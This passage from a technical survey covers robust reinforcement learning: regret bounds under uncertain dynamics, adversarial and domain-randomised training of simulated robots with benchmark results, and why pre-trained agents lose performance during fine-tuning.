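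C can also grow exponentially with the number of actions. He et al. construct problems with A actions in which C is 2^(2A) and the regret of any algorithm is at least of order 2^A √K. With ten actions, C is about a million, so the learner needs on the order of a million episodes to see the critical state once. Until then, it loses a constant amount in every episode in which it would choose the wrong action there.

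The construction also works for Kullback-Leibler sets, even though they rule out support shift. A radius of about 1.06 lets the probability of a transition rise from one in a million to one in ten. Ruling out support shift therefore guarantees only that the learner will eventually see the critical state.

ORBIT also has regularised versions, which replace the radius with a penalty weight λ and are faster to compute for total variation and Kullback-Leibler divergence. The Kullback-Leibler version no longer requires knowledge of p, but its regret bound contains a factor of e^(H/λ), which is about 22,000 for H = 100 and λ = 10.

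A task can have a finite C or a fail state without having both. Adding the broken state to the counterexample leaves C infinite, because the nominal environment never breaks the robot, but OPROVI-TV can still learn the task. Conversely, C can be small in a task where the robot often falls in training but always has some chance of getting up, so falling is not a fail state.

### Tests of ORBIT

He and colleagues first tested the effect of C in a three-step problem with a total-variation radius of 1/3. The nominal environment leads to a critical state with probability β, and C is 3 + 1/β. One of the ten actions in that state is better than the other nine. After the learner trained for 1,000 episodes, He and colleagues measured its average reward under the worst-case dynamics. The best policy earns 0.5 for every value of β, but the learned policy earned less as C increased.

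The amount of data explains this. When C is 5, the learner reaches the critical state about 500 times. The plot in He and colleagues' conference slides extends to a ratio of 20, where the learner reaches that state about 59 times, or roughly six times per action. In the worst case, 39% of episodes still reach it.

In a second small problem, the test environment diverted some of the probability of reaching a rewarding end state to a worthless one. The non-robust policy's reward fell sharply as the diverted share grew. Once the share exceeded 0.6, all the robust policies did better than the non-robust one.

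The largest test used Frozen Lake, a standard grid puzzle in which a walker must cross ice to a goal without falling into a hole. During training, the walker slipped sideways on 10% of its moves. During testing, up to 30% of its chosen moves were also reversed. After 1,000 training episodes, the robust policies reached the goal more often than the non-robust one in most cases.

This is modest support for the theory. With a total-variation set, C is infinite on this map, because the adversary can drop the walker into a hole on the first move, which cannot happen under the nominal dynamics. ORBIT's theorem therefore does not apply, although OPROVI-TV's does because the holes are fail states. The bonus in ORBIT's theorem would also have kept every estimate at its ceiling for all 1,000 episodes on this 16-square map, so the learner could not have told good actions from bad ones. He and colleagues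 used a much smaller bonus, chosen by tuning. They also tuned the radius or penalty weight of the robust versions, a setting that the non-robust version lacks.

### Large state spaces and several agents

The bounds so far grow with the number of states. Liu, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, replace this number with d, the number of features that describe each state and action. They assume that the next-state probabilities are linear in these features, in the nominal environment and after any change the adversary makes. After K episodes, the average shortfall of their algorithm, We-DRIVE-U, is at most of order

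dH · min{H, 1/ρ} / √K.

With 10 features, a horizon of 100 and a radius of 0.1, reaching an average shortfall of 1 takes about 100 million episodes, regardless of the number of states. The previous best bound on the shortfall was 100 times as large for these values. Liu and colleagues also prove the first lower bound for this setting. Unlike the lower bound for ordinary linear problems, it depends on the radius.

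We-DRIVE-U changes its policy rarely, so it takes less computation to run than earlier algorithms, which recompute their policy in every episode. Over a million episodes with the same values, it would switch policies about 23,000 times, up to a constant. According to He and colleagues, the earlier linear results from this line of work also rely on a fail state.

With several agents, the next state depends on everyone's actions, so each agent must prepare for the others as well as for changed dynamics. Lu and colleagues extend OPROVI-TV to a game between two players with opposite interests. The learner controls one player and can observe the actions of the other, who may adapt between episodes. The algorithm's regret, measured against the value the learner could guarantee against any opponent and any permitted dynamics, still grows as √K. The proof requires the worst state to be worth zero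 whatever the two players do, which an absorbing fail state again ensures.

*Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers any number of agents, each with its own rewards and uncertainty set. Its algorithm, MORNAVI, controls all the agents and looks for an equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent can gain by deviating alone. Support shift again makes regret proportional to K unavoidable in general, but regret of order √K is possible with total-variation sets if each agent has fail states.

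Even without support shift, Farhat and colleagues prove that regret can be as large as the square root of K times the number of joint actions. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, and a sixth agent raises this to a million. In ordinary games, some algorithms avoid this growth because each agent can learn from its own experience without estimating the full dynamics. Farhat and colleagues argue that a robust learner generally needs the full dynamics to work out the worst case, although some uncertainty sets are exceptions.

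For Kullback-Leibler sets, MORNAVI needs no fail state, but its sample bound contains a factor of e^(2H²), which is about 5 × 10²¹ for a task with H = 5 steps. Farhat and colleagues say that 1/p can replace this factor, where p is the smallest positive transition probability. That may not help much, since p can be exponentially small, as in He and colleagues' hard problems.

### Combining a dataset with new experience

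A learner that already has a dataset does not have to explore from scratch. *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data* (Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar, 2024) extends RFQI's approach to this case with an algorithm called HyTQ. HyTQ penalizes total variation from the nominal dynamics with a weight λ instead of limiting it to a radius. In each round, it runs the current policy in the nominal environment and adds the new transitions to the original dataset. It then repeats RFQI's two fits (of the dual variable and of the Q-function) at each step of the task, working backwards from the last.

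RFQI's dataset had to cover every policy, but HyTQ's only has to cover what the optimal robust policy encounters in the nominal environment.

The dataset ensures that the learner has evidence about the best policy, which might take a long time to find by exploration, while the new transitions correct overestimates of other actions. For example, if the best robust policy always pushes the cart gently, the cautious operator's records cover it well. They contain little information about hard pushes, but if the learner overestimates those, it will try them and correct its estimates.

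The new experience still cannot include a state that only the worst case reaches. HyTQ's framework excludes such states by limiting the adversary to transitions that are possible in the nominal environment. Like RFQI, HyTQ also assumes a fail state, so coverage of the nominal environment is enough.

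## Simulation experiments: adversaries, randomised dynamics and benchmarks

The impossibility result for learning by interaction applies to a learner that can run only the nominal environment. With a simulator, an engineer can also change the environment, for example by pushing the robot or making its legs heavier, and train the policy under those changes. Most deep-learning methods for robustness rely on this.

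These methods still cannot compute the worst case exactly, because the states are continuous and the policy is a neural network. Each replaces the inner minimum with a quantity it can estimate, such as the return against a second, adversarial network or the lowest return among a few altered simulators.

### A second network as the adversary

Lerrel Pinto and coauthors introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) in 2017. It turns the imaginary adversary of the robust decision process into a neural network that pushes the robot. On a one-legged robot, for instance, the policy controls the joints while the adversary applies a force to the foot. The adversary's reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. Training alternates between the two networks:

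1. Hold the adversary fixed. Run the policy in the simulator while the adversary pushes, and update the policy to raise its return.
2. Hold the policy fixed. Run both again, and update the adversary to lower the policy's return.
3. Go back to the first step, so that each network adapts to the latest version of the other.

A force changes where the robot ends up, so an adversary that chooses a force in each state is in effect choosing the dynamics there. The limit on the force corresponds to the radius. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark of robust algorithms, limited the force on the foot of the simulated robot Hopper to 5 newtons. Such an adversary is much weaker than one with a total-variation set, which could move the robot to any state.

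The policy and the adversary must be kept in balance during training. For a maze and a car-racing task, Chen and colleagues gave the policy at least two blocks of updates for every one the adversary received, and randomly switched off the adversary's force some of the time. Presumably this keeps the adversary from overwhelming a policy that has barely learned to move. Another option is to introduce the adversary only during fine-tuning, when the policy already works.

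Adversarial training may not find the robust policy even when the agent and adversary are evenly matched. Zouitine and colleagues warn that gradient updates can stop at a point where small changes help neither network, even though a very different adversary would harm the agent more.

### Domain randomisation

The main rival to adversarial training replaces the worst case with an average. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws physical parameters ξ, such as friction and mass, from a range that the engineer has chosen. The objective is

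max over π of [ average over ξ of J(π, P_ξ) ],

where P_ξ is the dynamics with those parameters. This is easy to implement, since there is no opponent to train and any reinforcement learning algorithm will do.

A policy with a high average return can still do badly in the worst case. Suppose a bold policy earns 100 on a dry track and 20 on ice, while a careful one earns 70 and 60. If one episode in ten is icy, the bold policy averages 92 and the careful one 69, so domain randomisation, which maximises the average, selects the bold policy. A robust planner selects the careful one because its worst result is 60 instead of 20. The EPOpt algorithm falls between the two, training only on the worst-performing fraction of the sampled environments.

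### Policies that beat only their own adversary

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) argue in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* that training against a single adversary can leave a policy fragile. In their example, a robot must walk east while an adversary supplies a crosswind. If the wind always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall over when the wind stops or comes from the south. An adversary that picks a new direction at every step is no better, because its pushes cancel out on average and the robot never faces a persistent wind.

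The proposed remedy, RAP (Robustness via Adversary Populations), trains several adversaries from different random starting points and draws one of them for each episode. If the policy overfits to one adversary, another can exploit it. Each adversary adds a disturbance of up to 0.25 to the policy's motor commands, which range from −1 to 1. All the networks learn with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard on-policy algorithm.

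Vinitsky and colleagues tested for fragility by repeating the training with different random seeds and testing each policy against adversaries from the other runs. Policies trained against one adversary earned high rewards against that adversary and much lower ones against the others, even though all the adversaries had the same limits. Policies trained against three adversaries generally held up against all of them.

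The reward at the end of adversarial training can therefore be far above the robust value, especially if the adversary is weak or predictable.

They then removed the adversaries and changed the physics. The table gives the average reward over eight held-out tests on each of three simulated robots. In these tests, different parts of the body had unusually high or low friction. The domain-randomised policies had trained with varied mass and friction.

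| Robot | No adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

A single adversary helped here, most clearly on Hopper. But on a separate grid of mass and friction values, it lowered Hopper's average from 1,182 to 1,094, while three adversaries raised it to 2,039. On Ant, the number of adversaries made almost no difference. Hopper's held-out results peaked at about three adversaries. Vinitsky and colleagues had expected diminishing returns, because each adversary gets fewer episodes when the total is fixed.

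Pinto and coauthors reported better results with one adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the difference may be because the earlier adversary was designed to apply forces to carefully selected leg joints.

Domain randomisation did best on Hopper and Ant but failed on Half-Cheetah. There it scored 3,864 on the grid of mass and friction values, against 5,659 for ordinary training, although it had trained on exactly the range that the grid covers. Its average performance was poor, so optimising for the average rather than the worst case cannot explain the failure. Vinitsky and colleagues attribute it partly to the difficulty of the optimisation. The policy had learned to do well at low friction by sacrificing performance everywhere else. When they moved the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomisation became the most robust method.

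### Adding one worst-case model at a time

RARL and RAP train the policy against opponents that keep changing. IWOCS, the incremental search of Zouitine and colleagues, instead trains the policy in one fixed environment at a time, so any standard RL algorithm can train it.

Suppose a cart has to choose between a hard push and a gentle one, with these invented values:

| Environment | Hard push | Gentle push |
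|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 9 | 8 |
| Icy | 2 | 6 |
| Sticky | 7 | 3 |

Training in the nominal environment produces a policy that pushes hard. The search finds that this policy does worst on ice, where it earns 2. IWOCS adds the icy model and assigns each action its lowest value so far, which is 2 for the hard push and 6 for the gentle one. The policy switches to gentle pushes, with a predicted value of 6. The next search finds the sticky track, where gentle pushes earn only 3. Adding this model lowers the gentle push's value to 3, but the hard push's is still 2, so the policy keeps using gentle pushes. No environment now gives it less than the predicted 3, and the algorithm stops. If the second search had missed the sticky track, IWOCS would have stopped with a predicted value of 6, twice the true worst case.

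The search could try every wind strength in the small windy grid, but it cannot try every possible model when several physical parameters vary continuously. Zouitine and colleagues call the method's choice of the next model heuristic. They report that a deep-learning version is competitive with leading robust algorithms on standard control benchmarks. Each added model requires another full round of training, but few rounds may be needed if most of the danger comes from a few environments.

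### DR-SAC: the dual formula with a fixed dataset

*DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) learns from a fixed dataset rather than altering a simulator, and protects against the worst-case dynamics in a Kullback-Leibler set around the nominal dynamics. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains a critic and a policy together and rewards the policy for varied actions. DR-SAC replaces the average value of the next state in the critic's target with the dual formula for the worst case, which requires finding the best multiplier λ.

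Two difficulties arise in continuous problems. First, every state-action pair needs its own λ, so DR-SAC trains a network to predict λ for all of them, much as RFQI does for total variation. On Pendulum, a task with a single swinging pole, training took 4.7 minutes with this network and 260 minutes when the algorithm solved for each λ separately, with similar robustness. Second, putting a single observed next state inside the logarithm introduces bias, so DR-SAC trains a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate samples resembling its data, to produce many possible next states for each recorded state and action.

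The tests used five simulated tasks, each with a dataset of a million transitions. The policies that collected the data acted at random 30% or 50% of the time, so the data covered many actions. On LunarLander, in which a spacecraft must land gently, DR-SAC scored 240 after a 20% change in engine power, while every other algorithm fell below 180. On HalfCheetah, it stayed above 6,300 when the damping of the back leg varied by up to 50%, while SAC fell below 5,950. On Pendulum, it did 35% better than SAC when the pole's length changed by 20%.

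DR-SAC earned 9.8 times as much as SAC when LunarLander's engines lost 30% of their power. The ratio is not very informative, because LunarLander's rewards can be negative and dividing by a score near zero gives a large ratio. DR-SAC earned 240 with normal engines. If it earned no more than that with weakened engines, SAC earned at most about 25, while a random policy scores about −214. SAC therefore performed much worse than with normal engines, but still far better than a random policy.

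Cui and colleagues tried several radii on each task and kept the one that gave DR-SAC the best results. This gave DR-SAC an advantage over SAC, which has no radius to tune. On three tasks they also used the same radius for RFQI, the other robust method. RFQI uses total variation instead of Kullback-Leibler divergence, so the same radius defines a different set, and RFQI might have done better with a radius chosen for it. The training times are easier to compare. On LunarLander, DR-SAC took 36 minutes and RFQI took 238.

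It is also unclear how the tested changes relate to the uncertainty set. Pendulum's simulator is deterministic, so each state and action has exactly one next state. Changing the pole's length leads to a different next state, which had zero probability under the original dynamics. A Kullback-Leibler set around the exact dynamics would therefore contain only those dynamics, whatever its radius. DR-SAC still becomes more cautious because its autoencoder generates a spread of next states around the true one. The improvement under a longer pole is therefore an experimental finding that the theory of Kullback-Leibler sets does not predict.

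### RAPO: a dual adversary and harsher models

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) uses the same dual formula but obtains the spread of next states from a collection of simulators with different physical parameters. Its algorithm, RAPO, applies two kinds of pessimism to these simulators.

The first favours simulators in which the current policy does badly. For each simulator k, RAPO runs one step from a sample of recorded states and averages the critic's value of the resulting states. Calling this average h_k, it then draws the simulator with a probability proportional to

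(original probability of k) × exp(−β h_k),

where β depends on how far the probabilities may move from the original ones. Suppose three equally likely simulators have averages of 10, 9 and 5. With β = 0.2, RAPO draws them 20%, 25% and 55% of the time. Domain randomisation would draw each a third of the time, while a pure worst-case method would use only the last.

The second kind of pessimism is applied separately at each state and action. RAPO draws several next states from the reweighted simulators and applies the dual formula to their values. A network, AdvNet, predicts the multiplier, here written as η = 1/λ, and a numerical search corrects the prediction to fit the permitted divergence. Because each simulator is deterministic, this step again shifts weight between simulators, but it can give more weight to one with a heavy robot in one state and to one with a slippery floor in another.

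Kim and Sreenath trained policies for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and varied its mass, inertia, friction and motor strength one at a time between 0.5 and 1.5 times normal. Within the training range of 0.8 to 1.2, RAPO performed about as well as PPO. Outside it, RAPO had higher returns than PPO, domain randomisation, RARL and EPOpt. Results on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper were similar, although the methods' returns were closer together on Ant. Increasing the number of simulators from 4 to 16 raised RAPO's normalised return on Ant from 0.50 to 0.62, but using 32 gave no further improvement, with a return of 0.61.

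A harder test used a simulated quadrotor drone carrying a load on a flexible cable. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. In the test, the load weighed 0.5 kg (nearly twice as much as the drone), the cable was 1 m long, and the random disturbances were twice as strong. The errors below are the typical distance between the load and its intended path.

| Method | Crashes in harder conditions | Error in harder conditions (cm) | Error in training conditions (cm) |
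|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

The errors exclude flights that crashed, which makes the other methods look better, so RAPO's real advantage is probably larger than the distances suggest. The crash rates are less certain. Kim and Sreenath report using 20 episodes, but no number of crashes in 20 episodes gives a rate of 12% or 16%. If RAPO flew 20 times without crashing, its true crash rate could still be as high as about 14%.

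Removing either kind of pessimism lowered returns on Walker2d outside the training range, and removing both lowered them most. The benefit of AdvNet is hard to interpret. The version without AdvNet did worse, but it found the multiplier by numerical search alone, with a limited number of iterations. The full version also corrects its multiplier by numerical search, so AdvNet may help mainly by giving that search a good starting point.

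### RobustRLlib: comparing the methods

Each of these studies chose its own tasks, disturbances and baselines, so their numbers cannot show which method is best. Two earlier benchmarks, RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium, each compared four robust algorithms. RobustRLlib, released in October 2026, covers 17, together with six standard ones, and tests them under 273 perturbation settings. It includes RARL, domain randomisation, RFQI and RAMBO, but not RAP, IWOCS, RAPO or the DR-SAC of Cui and colleagues. (Its tables do contain a "DR-SAC", but this is SAC with domain randomisation.)

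The main comparison covers 14 robust and six standard algorithms under 220 settings, on tasks that include walking, reaching, maze navigation and driving. Chen and colleagues trained each algorithm with five random seeds, froze the policies, and ran 20 episodes per setting. They grouped the settings into four levels of severity, which for the walking robots meant changing gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. On most tasks, a score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to a good reference policy.

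Robust algorithms scored higher on average at every level of change, but their lead fell from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the harshest. Both groups' scores fell as the changes grew.

Even the average lead overstates what robustness adds, because some robust methods build on better standard algorithms than others. Chen and colleagues also compared methods with their own base algorithms where a match was available:

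| Type of method | Lead over the average standard algorithm | Lead over its own base algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Online, altered learning rule | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| Online, altered environment | 9.6 | 6.6 |
| Offline, altered learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Offline, altered data | 7.6 | −0.1 |
| Offline, generative model | 9.8 | 2.5 |

Most of the generative methods' apparent lead in the first column, the largest there, comes from their base algorithm, IQL, a conservative offline method. Their lead over IQL itself could be chance, since its 95% interval, −0.3 to 4.9, includes zero. The second column also covers few methods, with only one in each of the offline rows for altered learning rules and altered data. It leaves out RFQI and RAMBO because neither had a matching base algorithm in the comparison.

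Unequal training may explain part of the remaining gains. ATLA, a family of online methods, trains an adversary that distorts what the policy observes. Chen and colleagues trained ATLA policies for about 5 million steps, as in its official configuration, but ordinary PPO for only 2 million. The strongest version, ATLA-SA, also has a memory of recent observations, which can help a policy infer what has changed. Domain randomisation had a different advantage on the walking robots, because it trained with small variations in gravity, body shape and motor strength, the three properties that the tests varied more widely.

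Chen and colleagues conclude that the type of shift a method targets does not fully predict where it works best. They tested online and offline methods separately on Hopper under 22 kinds of disturbance. Among the online methods, SAC with domain randomisation, designed for changed dynamics, did best under both changed dynamics and delays. ATLA-SA, designed for distorted observations, did best under distorted observations and distorted actions. Among the offline methods, the leader varied with the type of shift. Nearly all of this evidence concerns one robot, so the rankings may not carry over to others.

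**Combined disturbances.** Real machines may face several changes at once. Chen and colleagues combined altered dynamics, delays and other disturbances on Hopper and on Pusher, a simulated arm that moves an object to a goal. They tested ATLA-SA and RORL, the strongest online and offline robust methods, and both fell below half their normal scores. The combination lowered scores more than any single disturbance, and altered dynamics was the most harmful single disturbance on both tasks. Delays alone cut Hopper's score by about two thirds, because a late correction can make a balancing robot fall. Some of the changes were extreme, such as multiplying the damping in Pusher's joints by up to 1,800, so a large drop there is unsurprising.

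**Performance and safety.** A policy can also earn a high return while harming the robot. When a simulated Franka arm had to open a drawer, PPO with domain randomisation matched the 99.6% success rate of SPiDR, a method that is also designed to limit a safety cost. But none of PPO's episodes stayed within the limit on joint strain, compared with 84% of SPiDR's.

### Which methods get past the impossibility result

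The impossibility proof used a robot that never falls in the nominal environment and so never learns the better way to get up. If an engineer adds an adversary that can knock the robot over, the robot practises getting up, and the learner has samples from altered dynamics as well as nominal ones. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the learner cannot change the dynamics.

RARL can cause a fall that none of the robot's own actions could cause, if its forces are strong enough. Domain randomisation and IWOCS can too, if they alter the environment enough to make the robot fall, but varying friction by 10% may not be enough. ATLA cannot, because it only misleads the policy about the current state and does not change the physics. RAP's adversaries have nearly the same limitation, since they can only add to the policy's motor commands.

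RAPO is harder to classify because Kim and Sreenath describe its training in two ways. In their published pseudocode, the policy runs only in the nominal simulator, while the altered simulators supply single next states for the critic's targets. The critic would then have to estimate the value of lying on the ground without any data on what happens next. Elsewhere, they describe training on a mixture of altered simulators, which would provide that data.

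DR-SAC, by Cui and colleagues, trains only on data from the nominal dynamics. Its Kullback-Leibler uncertainty set excludes any dynamics that lead to states the nominal dynamics never reach, so the impossibility result does not apply. If the real robot can fall but never does so under the nominal dynamics, DR-SAC has no more data about getting up than an ordinary offline learner.

### From tested settings to a worst case

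Researchers who choose which changes to simulate also choose the uncertainty set, usually without a theorem or measurements to justify it. An adversary that only pushes Hopper's foot, for example, cannot reveal a weakness to worn joints. Training and testing on the same few properties can also make a method look more robust than it is, because the engineer designed the training knowing what would change in the test.

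Combinations of changes are a particular problem. In RobustRLlib's main tests on walking robots, gravity, body shape and motor strength can each take nine values, including the normal one. That makes 729 combinations, but changing one property at a time covers only 25 of them. A policy can do well on average over those 25 and still do very poorly on some of the other 704.

Rare failures are easy to miss even in a setting that has been tested. A policy that falls in 5% of episodes has a 36% chance of completing 20 episodes without falling. An adversary can search for failures more efficiently than a fixed grid, but when it finds none, the policy may be robust or the search may have been too weak. Vinitsky and colleagues demonstrated this ambiguity by swapping adversaries. Policies that had seemed safe at the end of training failed against opponents with no extra strength.

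## Fine-tuning experiments with unchanged dynamics: why pre-trained agents lose performance

A pre-trained policy can lose performance during fine-tuning even when the environment does not change. In the experiments below, the dynamics are the same in pre-training and fine-tuning, so dynamics shift cannot explain the loss.

One clear example of this loss comes from Kitchen, a D4RL task in which a simulated robot arm must complete four chores in sequence. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) pre-trained agents on recorded data, then continued training on only the agents' new experience. With two standard offline methods, CQL and IQL, the success rate fell to nearly 0% and did not recover. Both methods worked as intended when the old data stayed in the training batches.

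Zhou and colleagues call a performance drop at the start of fine-tuning *unlearning*, even if the agent later recovers. They reserve *forgetting* for damage that further training can hardly repair. Some studies measure the size of the initial drop and others measure final performance, so their conclusions about the same remedy can differ.

### CQL and IQL

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Aviral Kumar and coauthors introduced in 2020, guards against extrapolation error by adding a penalty to the critic's usual training loss:

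α × [ average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions ].

Both averages are over the recorded states. Minimising the penalty lowers the estimates of actions that the policy is likely to choose but that are missing from the data, and raises the estimates of recorded actions. The weight α controls the strength of both effects.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns values only from recorded actions, then trains the policy to imitate those actions, giving more weight to those with high estimated values.

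Both methods produce a critic and a policy that violate the assumptions of an ordinary online algorithm. *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL* (Luo, Xie et al., 2024) distinguishes two mismatches. In an *evaluation mismatch*, the offline critic estimates something other than the current policy's value. CQL, for example, makes its estimates deliberately low. In an *improvement mismatch*, the policy's most probable action is not the one with the highest Q-value, because the offline method also trained the policy to imitate the data. IQL has both mismatches.

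### Calibration

Estimates that are all too low do little harm while the dataset is fixed, because the policy depends only on how they rank the actions. Their scale starts to matter when new data arrive.

Suppose the pre-trained policy's action has a true value of 10, but a conservative critic estimates it at 2. During fine-tuning, the agent tries a worse action with a true value of 5, and the critic corrects its estimate of that action to 5. The worse action now has the higher estimate, so the policy switches to it.

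Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, observed the signs of this process on a simulated pick-and-place task. After pre-training, CQL's estimates were far below the true returns, and they jumped when fine-tuning began. Performance fell, then recovered as the estimates moved to the right scale. IQL and two other offline methods did not collapse on this task, but they improved slowly.

Their remedy is to keep the estimates conservative but *calibrated*, which means that the estimated value of the learned policy must be at least the true value of some reference policy. They use the behaviour policy as the reference because the recorded returns show its value directly, without bootstrapping. Cal-QL changes one term of CQL's penalty, replacing Q(s, a) in the first average with

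max{ Q(s, a), V^μ(s) },

where V^μ(s) is the reference policy's value in state s. Once an estimate falls below that value, the penalty stops pushing it down.

If the behaviour policy earns 6 in the example, calibration keeps the good action's estimate at about 6 or more, and the action worth 5 no longer looks attractive. An action worth 7 could still look attractive, so calibration protects only against actions worse than the reference. Cal-QL outperformed earlier methods on 9 of 11 fine-tuning tasks.

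These runs mixed offline data into the training batches throughout. When Zhou and colleagues removed the offline data in the kitchen environment, Cal-QL's performance also dropped. It later recovered but did not easily exceed its pre-trained level.

### The downward spiral

To find out what the offline data contribute, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Cal-QL in the kitchen environment four times, drawing 0, 5, 10 or 25% of each training batch from the offline dataset. They tracked the critic's error (the gap between its estimate and the bootstrapped target) separately on offline and new data.

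The error stayed small on new data in all four runs, but on old data it grew as the share of old data shrank, and the average Q-value on old data diverged. An engineer who monitored only the training loss would therefore have missed the problem. CQL and IQL behaved similarly, and Cal-QL diverged the least of the three.

The estimates for new experience also went wrong at first, and here the cause lies in the bootstrapped target. Suppose that the agent takes an action with no immediate reward and arrives in a state where the policy chooses an action that the old data lacked. That next action is truly worth 10, but conservative pre-training has left its estimate at 2. With γ = 0.99, the target for the first action is

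0 + 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, instead of 0.99 × 10 = 9.9.

If the critic had correctly valued the first action at 9.9, training on this target makes its estimate worse. The action one step earlier then gets a target of about 1.96, and the error spreads back along the trajectory in the same way. If the agent keeps training with CQL or Cal-QL, the conservative penalty also keeps lowering the estimates of unseen actions, so the next round of targets may be even lower. Zhou and colleagues call this the *downward spiral*. By the time the values recover, training on the bad estimates has already made the policy lose its skill.

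This seems to contradict Nakamoto and colleagues, who saw the estimates jump upwards. Both studies start from estimates that are too low, but Nakamoto and colleagues kept the old data, which include many actions with well-supported values. Without that data, the critic has to learn the right scale from a few new trajectories whose targets come from its own low estimates.

Excessive pessimism explains the results for CQL and Cal-QL better than those for IQL. IQL's values also fell when fine-tuning began, although it has no penalty that lowers the values of unseen actions, so pessimism cannot fully explain the drop.

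### A warm-up of 5,000 steps

Zhou and colleagues propose Warm-Start RL (WSRL), a remedy that doesn't need the pre-training data. It first runs the pre-trained policy for 5,000 steps without updates and stores the experience in the replay buffer. It then fine-tunes with soft actor-critic, using ten critics, four updates per step and no conservative penalty.

The frozen policy mostly visits states and actions similar to those in the old data, where the critic's estimates are less pessimistic. The critic's first targets are therefore closer to the true values, and it can correct the scale of its estimates before the policy moves away from the old data.

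WSRL beat CQL, IQL and Cal-QL by a wide margin on seven tasks without old data. It usually also learned faster than versions of these methods that kept the whole dataset. Several variations support the explanation:

- Without the warm-up, performance was worse or varied much more between runs, and on a maze task the values and the error on old data diverged again.
- Filling the buffer with random actions helped little, so the benefit does not come simply from having more data before the first update.
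- The same number of transitions from the old dataset worked less well than fresh ones from the pre-trained policy.
- A warm-up of 1,000 steps was sometimes unstable, while one of 20,000 steps slowed later learning in one kitchen task.

WSRL raised a real robot arm's success rate at inserting a peg from 13 out of 20 attempts to 20 out of 20. This took 18 minutes, including 11 minutes of warm-up.

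Even with the warm-up, WSRL's performance dipped after the first 5,000 steps when evaluated at short intervals, but it recovered much faster than CQL's or Cal-QL's. Zhou and colleagues argue that no method can avoid a dip in every task without old data, because a tiny change in an action can turn success into failure when the reward is all or nothing.

### Forgetting states that the agent no longer visits

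A policy can also forget without any conservative critic. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) divides a task into states close to the start and states far from it, which the agent reaches only after it has mastered the close ones. Because the same network chooses actions in both, each update made while the agent practises near the start also slightly changes its behaviour in the far states. The agent gets no new data from the far states to correct these changes, so by the time it reaches them, it has lost the skill it learned in pre-training.

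This can happen in two ways. In a *state coverage gap*, the agent learned the far part of the task in pre-training but not the close part. For example, a robot may be able to pick up an object but not open the drawer that contains it. In an *imperfect cloning gap*, the agent is a slightly flawed copy of an expert who can do both parts. Its small mistakes compound over many steps, which is enough to keep it near the start.

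Wołczyk and colleagues tested both cases.

In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through a series of rooms full of traps. The agent learned the game from Room 7 onwards and then had to play from the first room. During ordinary fine-tuning, its success rate in Room 7 fell considerably. It reached that room again only about 20 million steps into training, and it never regained its original success rate there.

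In RoboticSequence, a simulated arm must hammer in a nail, push an object, unplug a peg and push another object around a wall. Pre-training covered only the last two stages. Ordinary fine-tuning did no better than training from scratch. After 100,000 steps, the agent's success rate on the last stage was zero, although it still gave a high probability to some of the right actions. It later relearned the stage with a different policy.

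In the dungeon game NetHack, the agent had learned to imitate a rule-based program from 115 billion recorded transitions. Before fine-tuning, it scored about 5,000 points but rarely left the first level. Ordinary fine-tuning made it worse, and it did not recover. Because the agent was pre-trained by imitation alone, CQL-style value underestimates cannot explain its decline.

The remedies all preserve old behaviour. One replays states from pre-training and penalises the policy for choosing different actions there than it did before fine-tuning. This let the robot complete all four stages 80% of the time, an average success rate of about 95% per stage. Another, called *kickstarting*, applies the same kind of penalty in the states the agent currently visits. It doubled the NetHack score to more than 10,000 points.

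Kickstarting failed completely in the two tasks with a state coverage gap. It forced the agent to copy the old policy near the start, where that policy had never learned what to do. It also had no effect in the far states until the agent reached them. The best remedy therefore depends on where the old policy performs well. Wołczyk and colleagues also warn that preserving a poor policy can prevent improvement. Their networks all had fewer than a billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to large language models.

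### Is the critic or the policy to blame?

If low values cause the initial drop, correcting the critic should prevent it. Three experiments suggest that this is not enough.

Luo and colleagues re-estimated the pre-trained policy's values without pessimism before fine-tuning. Performance still fell sharply and did not recover, because the new critic gave some actions higher values than the policy's own choice. Training became stable when they also lowered those values, using the policy's most likely action as the reference point. Zhou and colleagues froze the policy for 10,000 or 30,000 steps while the critic trained on new data, but performance dipped as soon as they unfroze it.

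In the third and most direct test, *ANCHOR* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2026) penalised the critic for moving away from its pre-trained version. A stronger penalty slowed the change in the critic, but performance still collapsed. Warm-ups of various lengths did not reliably prevent the collapse either.

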